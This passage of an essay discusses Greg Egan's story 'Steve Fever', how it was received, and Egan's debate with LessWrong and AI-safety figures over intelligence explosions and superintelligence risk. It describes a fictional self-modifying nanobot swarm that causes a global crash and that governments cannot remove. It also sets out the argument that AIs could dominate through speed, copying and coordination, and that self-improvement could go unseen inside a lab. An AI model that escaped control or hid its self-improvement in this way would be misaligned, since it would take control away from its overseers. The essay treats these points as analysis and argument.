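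The scenes won't all be happy. Lincoln assumes that the swarm plans to take its Steve from childhood to whatever age it needs. If that includes the last year of his life, each candidate who gets that far will have to learn that he has cancer and write the right e-mails about it.

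## How was the story received, and where does it stand in the argument over AI risk?

Few readers have written about any of this. Baez posted about the story on 27 October 2007, describing it in one sentence as being about "an artificial intelligence so stupid it believes what it reads on the internet". It's a good line but a little unfair, since the Stevelets test what they read. None of the six comments under his post mentions "Steve Fever"; they are about where to buy another Egan story and how mathematicians were faring on Wall Street.

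Science fiction professionals noticed it slightly more. Locus' *Recommended Reading* (2008), in which the trade magazine's editors and reviewers named their favourites of the previous year, includes it alongside two other Egan stories, "Dark Integers" and "Glory". Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2008* lists the 32 novelettes (long short stories) ranked in the magazine's poll. "Dark Integers" came third and "Glory" twelfth, but "Steve Fever" is not on the list. The database's *Greg Egan Chronology* shows Hugo nominations for the other two and no award or nomination for "Steve Fever".

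The best evidence that anyone in the field admired the story is that Dozois reprinted it, but he reprinted many of Egan's stories. io9's *25 Years of The Best Short Stories in Science Fiction* counts 19 in the first 25 volumes, more than by any other writer, and notes that Dozois often took two in a year. He took "Steve Fever" and "Glory" for this volume, and io9's reviewer thought "Glory" was better. *The Year's Best Science Fiction, vol 25*, a long review on the blog Visions of Paradise, discusses twelve stories from the book but neither of Egan's.

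The collections brought little more attention. A promotional description of *Crystal Nights and Other Stories*, reproduced on Risingshadow, says that in "Steve Fever" "the technology itself falls victim to its own hype". The Publishers Weekly review of the collection doesn't mention the story, though it does note Egan's forcefully worded introduction on the ethics of artificial intelligence. The story's entry on Worlds Without End has no reviews. Jon Cronshaw gave the story a short podcast episode, *Greg Egan*, whose blurb says that the nanobots have taken over the world. This is an overstatement, since Lincoln and his grandmother find a park a few blocks from the motel full of people pushing children on swings and playing with their dogs.

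*Oceanic*, one reader's page of notes on the 2009 collection, calls AI safety one of the book's themes and sums up the plot of "Steve Fever" as "Steve-flavoured paperclip maximisation", after Bostrom's thought experiment. Longer discussion by people who work on AI safety is hard to find, which is a little surprising because many of them grew up reading Egan. They argue about his novels and his opinions instead.

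### The joke about self-improving machines

The publisher's line about hype refers to the story's best joke. The websites that encouraged the swarms promised an intelligence explosion, and the Stevelets run the kind of self-modifying software that was supposed to produce one. But in the MIT Technology Review text, "countless crucial tasks" are still beyond them. The narrator says that even with the help of "dexterous mutant rats", Steveware Version 2 was never going to re-engineer space-time or bring Steve back in a virtual world. The time machine and the simulated Steve look like further attempts at the same two jobs, this time with human help.

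Modifying themselves has helped the Stevelets multiply and stay ahead of the experts. But they never reach the point where each improvement makes the next one easier, as an intelligence explosion would require.

Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends partly on how long each machine takes to design a better one. Suppose the first takes a year, and each successor needs half as long as the one before. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so any number of versions would arrive within two years. If instead the easy improvements come first and each version takes twice as long as the last, the first ten would take 1,023 years. People who expect an explosion think the real figures will look like the first series, at least for a while. The Steveware's experience looks more like the second, but that isn't evidence about real machines, since Egan decided what the Steveware would find.

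Egan doesn't always decide it the same way. In "Crystal Nights", from the same period, a billionaire breeds a new species inside a supercomputer, and the creatures work out the physics of the outside world and use it to escape him.

### Could anything be beyond human understanding?

Egan made an argument that bears on the question in a 2008 interview with the philosopher and critic Russell Blackford for the Australian magazine *Aurealis*. Blackford posted an excerpt the next year (Blackford, 2009, *Interview with Greg Egan*). He had asked Egan about the way science keeps showing that humans are less special than they thought. Egan replied that this has a limit, because humans have already crossed a threshold by mastering abstract reasoning.

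Egan argued by analogy with Turing completeness. A computer that can perform a few basic operations can be programmed, given enough time and memory, to do any calculation that any other computer can do. His 1988 Amiga 500, for example, could do nearly anything his 2008 iMac could if he sat swapping floppy disks all day. He suspected that "something broadly similar" was true of minds. Billion-year-old aliens might think faster and know more, but with enough patience and a very large notebook, people could understand whatever they had to say.

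Egan was talking about aliens and offered this as a suspicion, but readers on LessWrong took it as the reason he doesn't worry about superintelligence. It would be a reason not to worry if the danger were that machines could have thoughts no human could ever follow.

One of the good comments under Blackford's post points out that two chess programs can run on the same computer while one plays about 400 rating points better. Under the usual formula, the stronger program should take about ten points out of every eleven, so being able to run any program doesn't help much if you haven't got the good one. Another commenter says that earthworms have neurons too, so by Egan's reasoning they ought to understand us. That objection is weaker, because Egan's claim covers only beings that have mastered abstract reasoning, and earthworms haven't. The commenter would need to show that a second threshold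 exists above ours.

Egan also allowed one exception, which matters more than either objection. The old computer could do everything the new one could "apart from responding to external events in real time". Much of what people fear from AI falls under that exception. A company could lose its network on the first day of a cyberattack, even if its engineers could fully understand the attack after six months with a very large notebook.

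### Faster, more numerous and better coordinated

The best reply on LessWrong grants Egan's threshold for the sake of argument. The commenter argues that even if no machine ever has a kind of intelligence that people lack, AIs could still think millions of times faster than people. Once one AI had learned a skill, its owners could copy it instead of training another, so the number of skilled workers could grow very quickly. The copies could coordinate better than any human organisation, and each could match the best human in every field. The commenter adds that the Industrial Revolution changed growth rates enormously, even though the people who made it had the same brains as their ancestors.

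*Greg Egan and the SIAI?*, a LessWrong comment on the Blackford interview, says more bluntly that Egan should try telling his theory to the Aztecs or the people of Hispaniola. They could reason as well as the Spanish, and it didn't save them. Disease killed a great many of them, so the comparison is rough, but it does show that equal reasoning ability doesn't guarantee safety.

"Steve Fever" fits this reply better than it fits Egan's scepticism. The Stevelets have no higher form of intelligence and are fools by any ordinary standard. But through enormous numbers, close coordination and endless patience, they set off the Crash, and no government can get rid of them. Egan makes fun of the intelligence explosion, but he also describes an AI disaster that happens without one.

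### Egan and the people who worry about AI

Egan also criticizes the people who make the argument. His novel *Zendegi* (2010) includes a "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project", whose members expect to set off an intelligence explosion that produces a godlike being within weeks or even hours. A billionaire gives them his fortune in the hope of immortality, but he dies, and they spend the money on padded salaries and "empty verbiage". Another character boasts of an IQ of 160, offers half a million dollars to be the first person uploaded, and runs a blog called Overpowering Falsehood.

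*Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, a LessWrong post from the time, identifies the targets as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky helped found, and Overcoming Bias, the blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson wrote. The review it quotes finds the satire mild and rather feeble. It also notes the irony that Yudkowsky had called *Permutation City* the best science fiction book ever written and had credited Egan's *Diaspora* with changing how he thought about the future of AI.

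Egan's complaint became more precise in 2011, after Baez interviewed Yudkowsky for his blog. A comment in Egan's name, which LessWrong readers took to be genuine, accused Yudkowsky and Bostrom of making up probabilities for wildly unlikely scenarios and adjusting them until their own projects came out as the best use of anybody's money. The calculation he had in mind multiplies the size of a benefit by its probability. If a donation has a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people, it saves 8,000 lives on average, which beats almost any other charity. If the chance is one in a billion, the average drops to eight. Nobody can measure the difference between those two chances, so the result depends on which one the person doing the calculation chooses.

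This is a serious objection, and Baez seems to have shared some of it. But it applies only to people who think the chance is tiny. One LessWrong reader answered that a small risk each year builds up. A risk of 1% a year, if the years are independent, comes to about 63% over a century, which would justify some research without an elaborate calculation. Egan would presumably ask where the 1% came from. In a further comment, he wrote that Yudkowsky's arguments were appeals to intuition, and granted that the arguments on the other side were too.

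### A chatbot on the police force

Egan returned to these targets in *Death and the Gorgon* (2024), a novella published in *Asimov's*. A small-town sheriff investigates the collapse of a vault holding 107 frozen heads. Some of the dead had won their places in a lottery run by a charity called Optimized Giving. One father tells her that the charity gave his son three months to use his prize, because other people would be dying while he held the ticket, and that his son killed himself. Takács describes the novella in *#BogiReads* as a satire of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. Readers of *Asimov's* voted it their favourite novella of the year.

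Beth's husband would have objected to the Steveware. He doesn't want "some fool in the year 3000" to start from a generic person and adjust that person using whatever clues are left in a ruined brain. He says "you can't autocorrect a few keystrokes into a million-word autobiography". Beth agrees that resurrection, above all, shouldn't be done by halves. The characters' views aren't necessarily Egan's, but he gives them good lines, and nothing in the opening chapters suggests that he disagrees.

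The novella also has an AI, a police chatbot called Sherlock that Beth's deputy is testing and thinks is smarter than half the people he knows. It trades puns with him and writes a rap song about their partnership. When Beth asks for its theory of the case, it blames a commercial rival, but its only evidence is a set of financial statements showing that all the companies are doing fine.

LessWrong readers mostly took the satire well. *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"* admits that the community deserves it, and says that money is probably a large part of what went wrong with effective altruism. Readers were more critical of Egan's view of the technology. One objected to a line about Sherlock's "statistical tables", a phrase that nobody familiar with modern language models would use to describe them. Others brought up a long-running complaint on his website that Google kept attaching photographs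 of other men named Greg Egan to his biography. He wrote that it was laughable to think the company's AI would ever make sense of information on the web.

That prediction was wrong, since Google's language models now do this routinely. A defender on LessWrong replied that Egan was mocking the software of the day and had never claimed that machines couldn't think. This seems fair, given how many of his characters are conscious programs. In the argument under *An Angry Review of Greg Egan's "Didicosm"*, another LessWrong post, a commenter describes Egan's position similarly, saying that machines could in principle do what human minds do, but that Egan sees no evidence that systems trained on human language will develop human intelligence or wipe anyone out.

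Egan seems to have published no long statement on AI in 2025 or 2026. His website, as it stood in August 2026, mentions "slabs of text disgorged by chatbots" briefly and unfavourably, and he is still angry with Google about the photographs. He also published a story, "Understudies", in *Clarkesworld* in November 2025. According to Short SF Reviews' *Understudies by Greg Egan* (2025), it is about two friends on opposing teams in a mathematics contest, only one of whom has an AI-like device in his brain. The reviewer reads it as a direct analogy for what AI may do to people's jobs.

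### What the results of 2026 say

When Egan wrote "Steve Fever", an AI that read the Web and made its own plans was a comic invention. AI systems now do both, and much of the argument between Egan and his critics can be checked against how those systems have behaved.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, which would be roughly a century of nonstop work for a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, people supplied more of the key idea than it first appears. Either way, the result resembles what the LessWrong commenter described, because the agents succeeded through speed, copying and coordination,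 and nobody had to settle whether they had a higher kind of mind.

It also makes the Steveware a less convincing portrait of AI. Ten thousand agents would still be trying things at random if they were as bad as the swarm at telling promising ideas from mad ones.

A result from the following month fits Egan's view better. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Some of them may have used AI themselves, but this is roughly what Egan's threshold predicts. The machine found a proof first, and people could then follow and simplify it with a notebook of ordinary size.

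Neither result is an intelligence explosion. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index, and in September it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, ahead of the trend, and within days OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. This progress is very fast by the standards of 2007, and AI now does part of the research behind it, but it is still much slower than the weeks or hours in *Zendegi*. If one company's model had begun to improve itself without limit, its nearest rival would be unlikely to catch up in a week. The index covers only released models, though, so self-improvement of this kind could be starting inside a laboratory without showing up in the scores.
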